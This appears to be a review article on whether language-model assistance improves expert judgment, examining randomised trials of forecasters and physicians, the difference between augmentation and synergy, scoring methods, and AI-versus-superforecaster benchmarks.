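# Does Language Model Assistance Improve Expert Judgment Under Uncertainty?

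## What would it mean for a model to improve an expert's judgment?

A language model ("the model" from here on) is an AI system, such as ChatGPT, that is trained on large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. Since 2023, researchers running controlled studies have usually found that forecasters, physicians, managers and other analysts make better judgments when they can consult a model. But some of the studies also tested the model alone on the same task, and in several of those it did better than the people who could consult it. Whether assistance counts as a success therefore depends on whether we compare assisted experts with unassisted experts or with the model alone. It also depends on how we determine which judgment was right, which is hard in many of the fields where people turn to experts.

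### When experience teaches and when it doesn't

A weather forecaster who puts a 70% chance on rain tomorrow knows by tomorrow night whether it rained, and she makes thousands of such forecasts in a career. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked almost 13 million American forecasts of this kind against two years of records from 734 weather stations. In the colder half of the year, the National Weather Service's day-ahead forecasts gave an average chance of about 20%, and rain or snow fell about 22% of the time. That match is only weak evidence of skill, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. But Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, had already reported that weather forecasters can state "reliable", or "calibrated", probabilities,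 meaning that when they say 30%, it rains on about 30% of those days.

A political analyst who judged in 1997 how likely a country was to acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years had to wait until 2022 for the answer. Most long-range predictions never get a clear answer. In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy examined the track record of past forecasting exercises and learned little, because the forecasts were often too vague to judge, the facts needed to check them were hard to find, and the forecasters rarely put numbers on their confidence.

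In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, the psychologist Robin Hogarth (2002) calls a learning environment "kind" when people get accurate and timely feedback on their judgments, and "wicked" when the feedback is missing or misleading. In a wicked environment, people can grow confident in judgments that are quite wrong. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for identifying typhoid before symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues to make the diagnosis, and his predictions always came true because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next.

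Their everyday example is a personnel manager who hires on a test score. She never sees how the rejected candidates would have done. If the people she hires also get excellent mentors, they do well partly for that reason, and the test looks like a better predictor than it is. Hogarth and his co-authors distinguish random noise, which makes prediction harder but leaves the lessons of experience roughly true, from a systematic mismatch between the cases a person learns from and the cases she has to judge. When there is such a mismatch, as in the manager's case, more years in the job may not help.

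Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who spent much of his studying firefighters and other professionals whose intuition works, expected to disagree but mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two requirements for trustworthy intuition. The environment must offer valid cues to what is going on, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn them. A fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse can meet both. A trader with a feeling about a stock probably fails the first, since the price would already reflect any public information that predicted its movement. Both requirements can be met even when outcomes are uncertain, as when good poker players learn which bets are favourable despite losing some hands.

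Kahneman and Klein called long-range political forecasting impossible, citing a 2005 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than attentive newspaper readers did. That now looks too strong. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, and found that specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons, though not on changes to national borders. According to the Long Now Foundation, which hosted a talk by Tetlock, a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency also found people who were very good at predicting world events and whose skills others can learn. But tournament forecasters get precise questions and a score, and analysts often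 have neither in their ordinary work.

So it makes more sense to sort tasks than professions. Weather forecasters do better on rain than on hail. Physicians appear on both a list of professions with real expertise and a list of those without it, and Kahneman and Klein think this unevenness is typical. Here, an *uncertain domain* is a field where the evidence is incomplete and feedback on judgments is slow, noisy or missing. Much of medicine, management and political analysis fits this definition. Forecasting tomorrow's rain is uncertain too, but it doesn't fit because the feedback is quick and clear. People in uncertain domains have had little chance to find out how good their own judgment is, and Kahneman and Klein warn that feeling sure is a poor guide. The same lack of feedback would make it hard for them to find out how good a model's advice is.

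### Three conditions, two questions

A full study compares three conditions. *Unaided* people work with conventional resources only, such as reference books or a search engine. *Assisted* people can also consult the model. In the *model alone* condition, the model answers by itself. The assisted condition needs its own measurement because a model's test score doesn't show what will happen once a person can use the model, as Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*.

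With three scores in hand one can ask two questions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, define them formally, and in the terms used here they come to this:

- *Augmentation*: assisted > unaided
- *Synergy*: assisted > the higher of unaided and model alone

The second bar is never lower than the first, and it can be much higher when the model is more accurate than the expert. An invented example shows how a person can clear the first bar but not the second. A credit analyst has to predict whether each of 100 small firms will default within a year. She would get 60 right unaided, and the model alone gets 80 right. The table below shows how their correct answers overlap, and the last column gives her results when she can see the model's answers.

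| Who would be right alone | Firms | Right when assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 50 |
| Only the analyst | 10 | 7 |
| Only the model | 30 | 15 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 72 |

Her score rose from 60 to 72, which is augmentation, and a decent gain. But her employer could have had 80 by using the model's answers unchanged. She corrected the model on 7 firms but got 15 wrong that it had got right, so the final score was 8 lower than the model's own. If she had known each time whose answer to trust, she would have scored 90, which is 10 more than the model alone.

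Experiments have found synergy on some tasks but not on others. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment, with an earlier kind of AI system, in which people had to identify fake hotel reviews. The people alone were right 55% of the time, the system alone 73%, and the people with the system 69%. When the same experimenters used the same set-up for identifying birds in photographs, the people alone were right 81% of the time and the system alone 73%. Together they reached 90%, which is synergy because it is higher than either score alone. Across the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the combination on average beat the people alone, but not the better of the people and the system.

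The right test depends on the buyer's options. If the law or caution requires a physician to make the decision, the practical test is augmentation, or whether she decides better with the model than without it. If the model could do the task unsupervised, an employer paying for both a model and an expert will want to see synergy, where the two together outperform either alone, at least on whatever the study measured. A study that reports only unaided and assisted scores can't establish synergy because it leaves out how the model scores alone.

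### Who says the judgment was better?

All of this assumes that somebody can mark the answers. Studies do it in two ways.

An *outcome-scored* task takes its marks from what later happened in the world. The firm defaulted or it didn't. When the answers are probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.8:

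- if it happens, the cost is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- if it doesn't, the cost is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The score heavily penalizes confidence in the wrong direction, which gives forecasters a reason to report the probabilities they believe. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five events an 80% chance, and four happen. Her average score is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16, where lower is better. She would have scored 0.20 if she had claimed certainty all five times, and 0.25 if she had forecast 50% each time.

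A Brier score means little without knowing how hard the questions were. In the weather data of Bickel and colleagues, someone who said "22%" every day would have been well calibrated but useless, and would still have scored about 0.17. On questions that are close to coin flips, 0.17 would be impressive. Comparing scores is therefore safe when two groups answered the same questions, but risky across studies.

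In a *panel-scored* task, experts set the standard for marking by agreeing on the right answers or writing a rubric (a list of points a good answer should contain). Medical studies often work this way, using *vignettes*, which are written case descriptions that stand in for a live patient. Panels let researchers study judgments that can't quickly be checked against real outcomes. Strictly, a better score shows only that assistance moved people closer to what the panel thinks, which is often a good proxy for the truth. But the panel learned in the same environment as the people it is marking, and if that environment is wicked, both may make the same mistakes. A model trained on the profession's textbooks could then score well by repeating a shared error and lose marks for correcting one. Kahneman and Klein make a related point about how researchers identify experts. Peer judgment can tell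 a competent practitioner from a novice, yet experienced clinicians can outperform novices and still be less accurate than a simple statistical formula.

Outcome-scored studies avoid that circularity, but they need many questions because luck plays a large part in any one result. The questions must also resolve during the study, which favors short-range, easily checked questions within an uncertain domain. Some tasks fall in between. A vignette may come from a real patient whose biopsy eventually settled the diagnosis, so the answer is a fact about the world, but someone still chose which cases were clear enough to write up.

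### How the trials work

If a hospital let its physicians use a model and then compared those who did with those who didn't, it would learn very little about whether the model helped. The physicians who chose to use it might have been better to begin with, or might have used it only for their hardest cases. *Random assignment* avoids this problem by using chance to decide who gets access. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, so a later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the access.

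In a *parallel* trial, each person works either with the model or without it throughout. In a *crossover* trial, everyone does both, in random order. Because each person is compared with herself, differences in ability between people don't affect the comparison, and a smaller trial can detect the same effect. But the first condition can influence the second, a problem called carryover. A physician who spent the morning with a model may think differently in the afternoon without one. Other trials randomize each case, so one person handles a mix of assisted and unaided cases. Carryover is worse in these trials because nearly every unaided answer comes from someone who has already used the model.

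Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice published between 2023 and mid-2026. Of the 189 that randomised by person, 124 were parallel and 65 were crossovers. About three quarters of all the trials took place in a laboratory or used vignettes. Only 51 examined whether the effect changed as people got used to the tool or persisted after they lost access to it. Most of the others measured the effect on people who were still fairly new to the tool, and it could be better or worse after years of daily use.

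People with access to a model don't always use it, so researchers must decide whom to count. Suppose a trial gives half its physicians access to a model, and half the physicians in each group would consult one if they could. Without a model, these physicians score 60 and the others score 70. Consulting the model adds 10 points. The group without access averages 65. In the group with access, the users rise to 70 and the others stay at 70, so the average is 70.

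An analysis by *assigned condition* compares 70 with 65 and finds a gain of 5, which is what the hospital would get by buying access for everybody. An analysis by *actual use* compares users with non-users inside the access group, 70 against 70, and finds no difference, although the model helped every person who opened it. This is because it ignores the random assignment and compares two different sorts of physician. Dividing the effect of assignment by the share of people who became users because of it gives the gain for users (5 / 0.5 = 10). This works only if access makes no difference to people who never open the model, and the calculation must account for anyone in the unaided group who used a chatbot.

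An expert who opens a model may not follow its recommendation. Wang and Baiocchi apply the same division to single decisions, isolating those in which a person would have decided against the recommendation without seeing it but follows it after seeing it. Their method assumes that nobody abandons a choice just because it was recommended.

The last thing to check in any of these trials is who took part. Many studies cited as evidence about experts recruited students or people paid to do small tasks online. Of the 370 effects that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, 164 came from these online workers. Students and online workers may have more to gain from a model than specialists do and may be less able to catch its mistakes, so their results may not apply to cardiologists or intelligence analysts. From here on, this report therefore labels each study's participants as practising professionals,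 trainees, students or members of an online panel.

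## Do forecasters predict better with a language model?

Forecasting is a good first test because predictions can be checked against what happens, and neither the forecaster nor the model can look up an answer that doesn't exist yet. Researchers were pairing forecasters with machines well before ChatGPT. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, held a Hybrid Forecasting Competition on geopolitical questions. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), one of its aims was to learn whether people forecast better when they can see the predictions of time-series models, statistical programs that project past values forward. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-Augmented Predictions* that SAGE, a system from the competition, combined human and machine forecasts and beat a human-only baseline. But a combined forecast can improve even if the people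 contributing to it don't judge any better. Forecasters also couldn't ask the time-series models follow-up questions, which is most of what people do with language models.

### A good assistant and a deliberately bad one

In November 2023, Schoenegger and colleagues recruited 1,152 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most had no particular credentials as forecasters. Each person forecast six numbers that would become known about five weeks later, such as the closing level of a transport share index and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea in December. They earned $5, with a chance of another $100 for accuracy.

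Everyone got a link to a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT, and chance decided what was behind it.

- The *good assistant* was GPT-4-Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, with instructions to forecast like a superforecaster, the usual name for people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The instructions told it to start from base rates (how often similar things have happened before), weigh the evidence on both sides and give an estimate with a range.
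- The *noisy assistant* was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. It still gave numbers to anyone who asked.
- The control group got DaVinci-003, a much smaller and weaker model, with instructions not to forecast at all.

GPT-4-Turbo had no internet access, and its training data stopped in April 2023, seven months before the experiment. The researchers dropped 161 people who failed an attention check or never used the chatbot, which left 991. Dropping people after random assignment can unbalance the groups, but they applied the same rule to all three.

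The researchers measured how far each forecast was from the true value. Because the questions used different units, they divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. The control group's mean error was 0.89, compared with 0.68 for people with the good assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 for people with the noisy assistant (28% lower). The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance.

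The table below breaks this down by question. The first two columns show each assistant's error when the researchers gave it only the question. The other three show the people's mean errors.

| Question | Good assistant, asked directly | Noisy assistant, asked directly | Control group's error | Error with good assistant | Error with noisy assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
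| Migrants arriving by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted online | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–rouble rate | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The Bitcoin question asked for the network's hash rate, a measure of its total computing power, and many people entered numbers that were far too low. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that some confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars. The median answer in the noisy group was five orders of magnitude higher than in the other groups, which happened to put it nearer the truth. Without that question, the mean errors are 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 with the good assistant and 0.47 with the noisy one. The difference between the two assistants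 is then statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.024).

That is a more sensible picture, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the data. They also changed how they handled outliers. People could enter any number, and some entered very implausible ones. The preregistered plan, filed before any data were collected, was to trim the most extreme 5% of errors at each end in the control group only. The researchers instead trimmed all three groups, because under the original rule a few extreme entries made the groups' means differ by up to a factor of a thousand on some questions. The change looks right, since trimming only the control group would have removed its worst errors but kept those of the other groups, biasing the comparison against the assistants. Still, the average depends so heavily on a few extreme entries that the exact size of the gain deserves little trust.

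### Why did the bad assistant help?

An assistant built to give bad advice cut people's mean error by 29%, even with the Bitcoin question excluded. Its own answers were worse than the good assistant's on all six questions, and its answer on sea arrivals was nearly six times too high.

People may have filtered out the silly numbers, but the evidence that they did this well is weak. They clearly didn't just pass them on. If everyone had copied the direct answers, the noisy group's error would have been about 24 times the good group's on sea arrivals and 12 times on commercial flights. It was only twice as large on sea arrivals, and a fifth as large on commercial flights. However, the researchers had set the model to vary its replies from one run to the next, so people may have seen quite different figures in conversation. Anyone who ignored the assistant and typed something wild would also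 have raised the average error in either group.

A better explanation is that even a rough number helps people who have none. About nine tenths of the noisy assistant's advantage over the control group came from three questions: the share index, the hash rate and the flights. Its direct answers to those were off by 13%, 57% and 46%, which is poor forecasting but the right order of magnitude. Someone who doesn't know whether ten thousand or ten million flights operate worldwide on a given day gains a lot from an answer that is 46% too high. On the question where the direct answer was 471% too high, the noisy group did about as well as the control group. It did worse on the rouble, where a quick search gives a sensible guess. The question about AI papers fits this explanation less well, since people gained from an assistant that was off by 322%.

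The medians point the same way. Schoenegger and colleagues also took the median forecast on each question as a simple crowd forecast. Leaving out Bitcoin, the control group's median error averaged 0.15, against a mean error of 0.67 for individuals, so the control group's high mean came largely from people who were wildly wrong. The good assistant brought the median error down slightly, to 0.11. The noisy assistant nearly doubled it, to 0.28. In other words, the bad assistant reined in the wildest guesses and at the same time dragged the middle of the group away from the truth. People's filtering was not good enough to prevent that. (With Bitcoin included, the noisy group has the best median of the three, so this too hangs on one question.)

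Schoenegger and colleagues favour a third possibility, that discussing a question with a capable model that talks about numbers makes people think harder, however good or bad the numbers are. The study's design can't separate this effect from the value of a rough anchor, because the control chatbot was a weaker model than the other two and also refused to forecast.

The weak control group could inflate the gain from either assistant, though it can't explain why the two gains were similar, since both were measured against the same group. The researchers gave this group a chatbot, DaVinci-003, so that everyone would engage with the task to a similar degree, and they thought it was about as useful as what people could already get free online. They acknowledge that their data can't rule out that people forecast worse with a model than without one, though they think this is unlikely. Because the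 experiment has no unaided condition, it doesn't quite establish augmentation. It also can't test for synergy, because the researchers reported the models' direct answers as percentages and didn't score them alongside the people's forecasts.

It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to experts. The gain didn't differ between better and worse forecasters within the panel, whereas in other kinds of office work weaker performers gained more. But skill was measured only by three yes-or-no questions and by guesses about what other participants would say. One of the three questions was whether an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would happen anywhere on Earth in about five weeks, which was almost certain. Such a measure could perhaps separate careful people from careless ones, but it couldn't be used to identify experts. If the model helped mainly by supplying the right order of magnitude,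 an economist forecasting the rouble has less to gain than these participants did.

### Three ways to use the same tool

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot with the unaided and model-alone conditions that the 2023 experiment lacked. Ming recruited people by flyer in Berkeley, California. The main study had 42 students and 36 other local adults, in teams of three. Twelve teams worked unaided, and fourteen could consult one of four language models. Each team discussed ten questions, and then each member entered a personal forecast.

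The questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price can be read as a probability. All the questions resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Ming multiplied the Brier scores by 100, so someone who says 50% every time scores 25.

Ming sorted the people who had the model's help into three groups by how they used it. *Automators* took the model's answer and added little. *Validators* made their own guess first and used the model to check it. *Cyborgs* went back and forth with the model, considering what might make the forecast wrong while the model handled the data.

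| Who forecast | People | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models alone (average of four) | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

Ming objects to pooling the styles, because the average hides how differently they did. But the pooled figure is what random assignment actually tested, and it is easy to work out:

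(24 × 10.4 + 9 × 31.7 + 9 × 3.8) / 42 ≈ 13.6

Access to a model improved the average score from 14.7 to 13.6, a small gain given that the models alone scored 5.5. The nine Validators account for most of the gap between the assisted forecasters and the models. Without them, the assisted average would be 8.6, still worse than the 7.1 scored by the weakest of the four models alone.

The Validators scored 31.7, which is worse than they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. A score that bad requires confident wrong answers, and Ming thinks the Validators used the model to reinforce views they already held. But there were only nine of them, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 20.6 to 42.7, so they may have been slightly better than someone who always answers 50%. If the Automators mostly copied the model, they should have scored about the same as the models did, but their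 score was nearly twice as bad. Their prompts may have produced worse answers than Ming's, or they may have adjusted the model's numbers more than the label "Automators" implies.

Ming's main claim is about character. The Cyborgs scored higher than other assisted people on intellectual humility, curiosity and taking other people's perspectives. General cognitive ability predicted who forecast well without a model, but not who forecast well with one. In a side study, 30 more people used a model that Ming had adjusted to prompt their reasoning and withhold answers. The share of Cyborgs rose from 21% to 30%, but the would-be Automators did no better than unaided people, and everybody rated the tool 1 or 2 out of 10.

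These findings are tentative, and Ming calls the study a pilot that should lead to a larger preregistered one. The Cyborg and Validator groups have nine people each. Nobody assigned participants to the styles, so the humble and curious people might have forecast well however they used the model. Ming doesn't say whether whoever sorted participants into groups knew their scores. Teammates also discussed the same ten questions with the same model, so the nine Cyborgs could represent as few as three independent cases.

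Some of the numbers look odd. Ming excluded one participant for a Brier score below zero, which is impossible, so there must be an error in the data. The unaided group's confidence interval, 14.4 to 15.0, implies that the 35 individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. They should have varied far more, because luck has a large effect on scores. A person who gives one event an 80% chance scores 6 points worse over ten questions if it doesn't happen than if it does. Ming notes that the variation was low but doesn't explain it.

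The figures also don't quite support the statement that Cyborgs "matched or exceeded" the market. Their average score was 3.8, worse than the market's 3.5, and their confidence interval only just reaches 3.5. They did beat each of the four models, the best of which scored 4.6. If a larger trial confirmed that, it would be synergy for about a fifth of the people with access to a model. Most of the people with access would have done better to let the model answer the questions.

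### How well models now forecast alone

In 2023, GPT-4's forecasts in a real forecasting tournament were not significantly better than assigning 50% to every question. A good forecaster could add a lot to predictions like these. Forecasters can add much less to the predictions of newer models, and people now disagree about whether even the best human forecasters are still ahead.

Much of that argument concerns ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters. Half of its questions are *dataset questions*, which software generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are *market questions* from public forecasting platforms. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark, though less accurate than busy prediction markets. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute,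 which runs the test, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported that several systems were now level with superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. For the first time, a system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like judgment.

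"Level" here means that the test found no statistically significant difference between Cassi's accuracy and the superforecasters' (p = 0.41). The data are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest lead for either side. The Forecasting Research Institute makes the same point, and adds that the superforecasters last gave predictions in 2024 and that the statistical link between their questions and today's grows less reliable with time.

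Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly disputes that comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. The human baseline is a snapshot from July 2024 of individuals who worked largely alone and updated little. Superforecasters normally argue with each other and revise their forecasts, and randomised research has found that teams beat individuals. Many of the questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, have little in common with those that governments and companies pay to have answered. The forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, so perhaps the leading systems are mostly copying the market.

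*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of about 423,000 forecasts on ForecastBench, calculates what a forecaster would score on market questions by submitting the displayed price unchanged. On the benchmark's scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. ForecastBench's own baseline models score 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would give them 70.9, so on average they lowered their scores by changing it. Cassi scores 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6.

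The superforecasters could also see the market price, and some cited it in their written reasoning. The market half of ForecastBench therefore compares what people and machines can each add to a price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus allowed for having run 527 tests. Dominus describes this as losing to the price they were shown, which is a bit unfair because ForecastBench scores entries against the price on the day forecasts are due, ten days after the price in the prompt. 75% of the entries on the leaderboard do no better than the price they were shown.

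Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to a demonstrable win. When they are tested separately, as the two forecasters already at the centre of the dispute, each beats the market by more than chance would easily explain, though the superforecasters' result rests on 57 questions. That result is a small sign that proven forecasters can improve on strong numerical advice, which the typical participant in Ming's pilot couldn't do. But the advice was a market price, not a conversation with a model, and no matched group of superforecasters worked without it.

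Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the frozen baseline by running fresh contests. It picks ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", for their track records, and sets them against a team of the ten best bots, which it chooses by their results on separate questions. The head-to-head score compares the probability each team gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

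A score of zero means the bots and the Pros did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, which is roughly equivalent to giving a 41% chance to outcomes that the Pros gave 50%. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −1.25 on 99 questions in spring 2026, equivalent to about 49.4% against 50%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26. Neither of the 2026 gaps is distinguishable from zero.

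When Good Judgment published its objections in July, it could still point out that Metaculus's Pros had led in every contest by a large margin. That is no longer true now that the spring results, published in September, and the summer results, published in December, are in. Individual Pros still have an edge, but while nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, only four did in the summer. Adding more bots to a team doesn't help. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.1, partly because the weaker ones lower its score and perhaps also because models tend to repeat each other's mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the errors of three leading models correlate at 0.77.

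In the spring, Metaculus also gave the Pros more time than the bots (three days per question rather than an hour and a half) and let them read each other's forecasts and comments. This suits a comparison of each side near its best, and it addresses Good Judgment's complaint about superforecasters working alone. It also means that the bots now do about as well as ten professionals who consult each other and have far more time. All the questions are short-range, so the results don't show who would do better on a five-year forecast.

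### The missing experiment

Good Judgment holds that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters with AI. It repeats this in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, which describes a survey of superforecasters about the benchmark, published in February 2026. The median respondent expected AI to beat the human baseline by 2028, though many added that this wouldn't mean much, given how the test works. Nothing in the piece shows that a superforecaster with a model beats a superforecaster without one, or beats the model alone.

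Practitioners seem to be using language models without waiting for proof that they help. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. A year earlier he had argued that models couldn't compete with the best people, but he has changed his mind. He thinks the open question is how much human supervision a forecasting agent still needs. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also reports that a few top superforecasters are no longer confident they can beat the bots.

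If de Neufville is right about how top forecasters work, the Metaculus result is harder to interpret. Some of the Pros may have consulted models, in which case assisted experts and models alone performed about equally well. Or the Pros may have worked without models, in which case an assisted team might have won comfortably. The scores don't show which was the case. Spiro looked for signs that models had begun to influence the Metaculus crowd after ChatGPT's release and found none, but the study had too little statistical power to detect a small effect, and its measurement of the crowd's response began in early 2023, when models were much weaker.

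We found no controlled study that gave proven top forecasters a current model. The closest evidence comes from people on an online panel using a 2023 model, from Ming's students and neighbours, and from a tournament on Kickstarter projects that belongs with the studies of managers. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) used software to blend market and crowd forecasts with those of less accurate language models, which improved the market and crowd forecasts by 3.35%. An expert reading a model's answer might not gain as much from it.

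Researchers could randomly assign forecasters with established records to work with or without a current model, put the same questions to the model alone, and wait for the outcomes. The trial would need many questions. With 99 questions, the spring contest measured the gap between Pros and bots with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. That margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to one point would take about 1,300. Two groups of similar experts would probably make more similar errors than Pros and bots do, which would lower that number somewhat. It may be harder to keep the unaided group from using a model, since its members would have to give up, for months, a tool that many of them now use every day.

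## Do physicians diagnose better with a language model?

Unlike forecasting, medicine has randomised trials in which practising professionals have access to a language model. The trial that shaped the debate found no clear benefit to the physicians. Most later studies have found a benefit, and some found a large one.

### Fifty physicians and GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 American physicians over four weeks at the end of 2023. Nearly all worked in internal medicine. About half were fully qualified, and the rest were residents, who are still training in their specialty. The researchers randomly chose which physicians could use GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT at the time. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google or UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians. Each physician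 had an hour to work through up to six vignettes describing real patients. The vignettes had never been published, so they couldn't have been in GPT-4's training data.

The physicians didn't just name a disease. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each one, then chose the most likely and proposed next steps, such as further tests. The marks for a case worked like this:

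- 1 point for each plausible diagnosis on the list
- up to 2 points for the findings that support it, and up to 2 for the findings against it
- 2 points for the best final diagnosis, or 1 for a plausible or too general one
- up to 2 points for the next steps

The points add up to 19, which fits the published scores. The final diagnosis is worth only about a tenth of them, so the score mainly measures written reasoning. Two experts graded every case without knowing which group the answer came from, and met to settle any disagreement larger than 10%.

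Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated effect of access was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. The odds that the final diagnosis was at least partly right were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, but the interval (0.9 to 4.0) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

To test the model alone, the researchers refined a "zero-shot" prompt (one with no worked examples) in advance and used the same wording for every case, followed by the vignette and the questions. They ran it three times in separate sessions and mixed the unedited answers with the physicians' answers for grading. GPT-4's median score was 92%, and the researchers estimated its lead over the unaided group at 16 points. The interval for that lead is very wide, from 2 to 30 points, because it is based on three attempts at six cases.

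The chatbot's lead may come partly from thoroughness. A physician with about nine minutes per case might know which finding counts against her third-choice diagnosis and not bother to type it, whereas a chatbot fills in every box. But blank boxes are unlikely to explain all of a 16-point gap, and the physicians with GPT-4 could have used it to fill them in.

The trial can't show that models are no help to physicians, although many people took it that way. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The trial also used GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, and 16 of the 25 physicians who had access to it had previously used ChatGPT less than once a month or not at all.

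### Later studies

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest contrast. It reports a trial with 97 participants, mostly in France. Three quarters were nephrologists, and 11 were residents or interns. Together they completed 556 evaluations of difficult vignettes with both text and images. The control group worked without help. The assisted group answered each case, saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had generated beforehand, and could then change their answer.

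The researchers counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the physician's three. By that measure, the unaided group was right 37.2% of the time (95% interval 31.6% to 43.0%) and the assisted group 57.5% (51.3% to 63.5%). GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time. Assistance closed about half the gap between the unaided physicians and the model.

Physicians could have gained more from GPT-5's suggestions. In 178 responses, the physician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, and physicians corrected themselves in 85 of them. Only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, but the 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so the figure doesn't show how well physicians resist bad advice.

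Before they saw the suggestions, physicians in the assisted group were right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the control group. This difference matters for interpreting other studies as well. Perhaps the assisted physicians put less effort into their first answers because they knew they would get a second. If so, comparing the same people before and after (a gain of 32 points) exaggerates the benefit, and the comparison between groups (20 points) is more reliable. Or chance may have put weaker physicians in the assisted group, whose median experience was 10 years, compared with 15 in the control group. In that case, the true gain would be larger than 20 points.

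Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, replaced the written case with a conversation, so physicians had to take the history themselves. Thirteen qualified family physicians from Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients voiced by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Physicians were randomly assigned, case by case, to work with or without an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. The researchers deliberately chose 40 difficult cases.

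The physicians had the right diagnosis among their final three in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). For the diagnosis they put first, the gain was 9.2 points, and the interval includes zero (−1.0 to 20.1). Consultations took about 35 seconds longer with the assistant. At least one author lists the company that makes the product as an affiliation, but the team published the data and code, and the judges of the diagnoses didn't know whether a physician had seen the assistant's suggestions.

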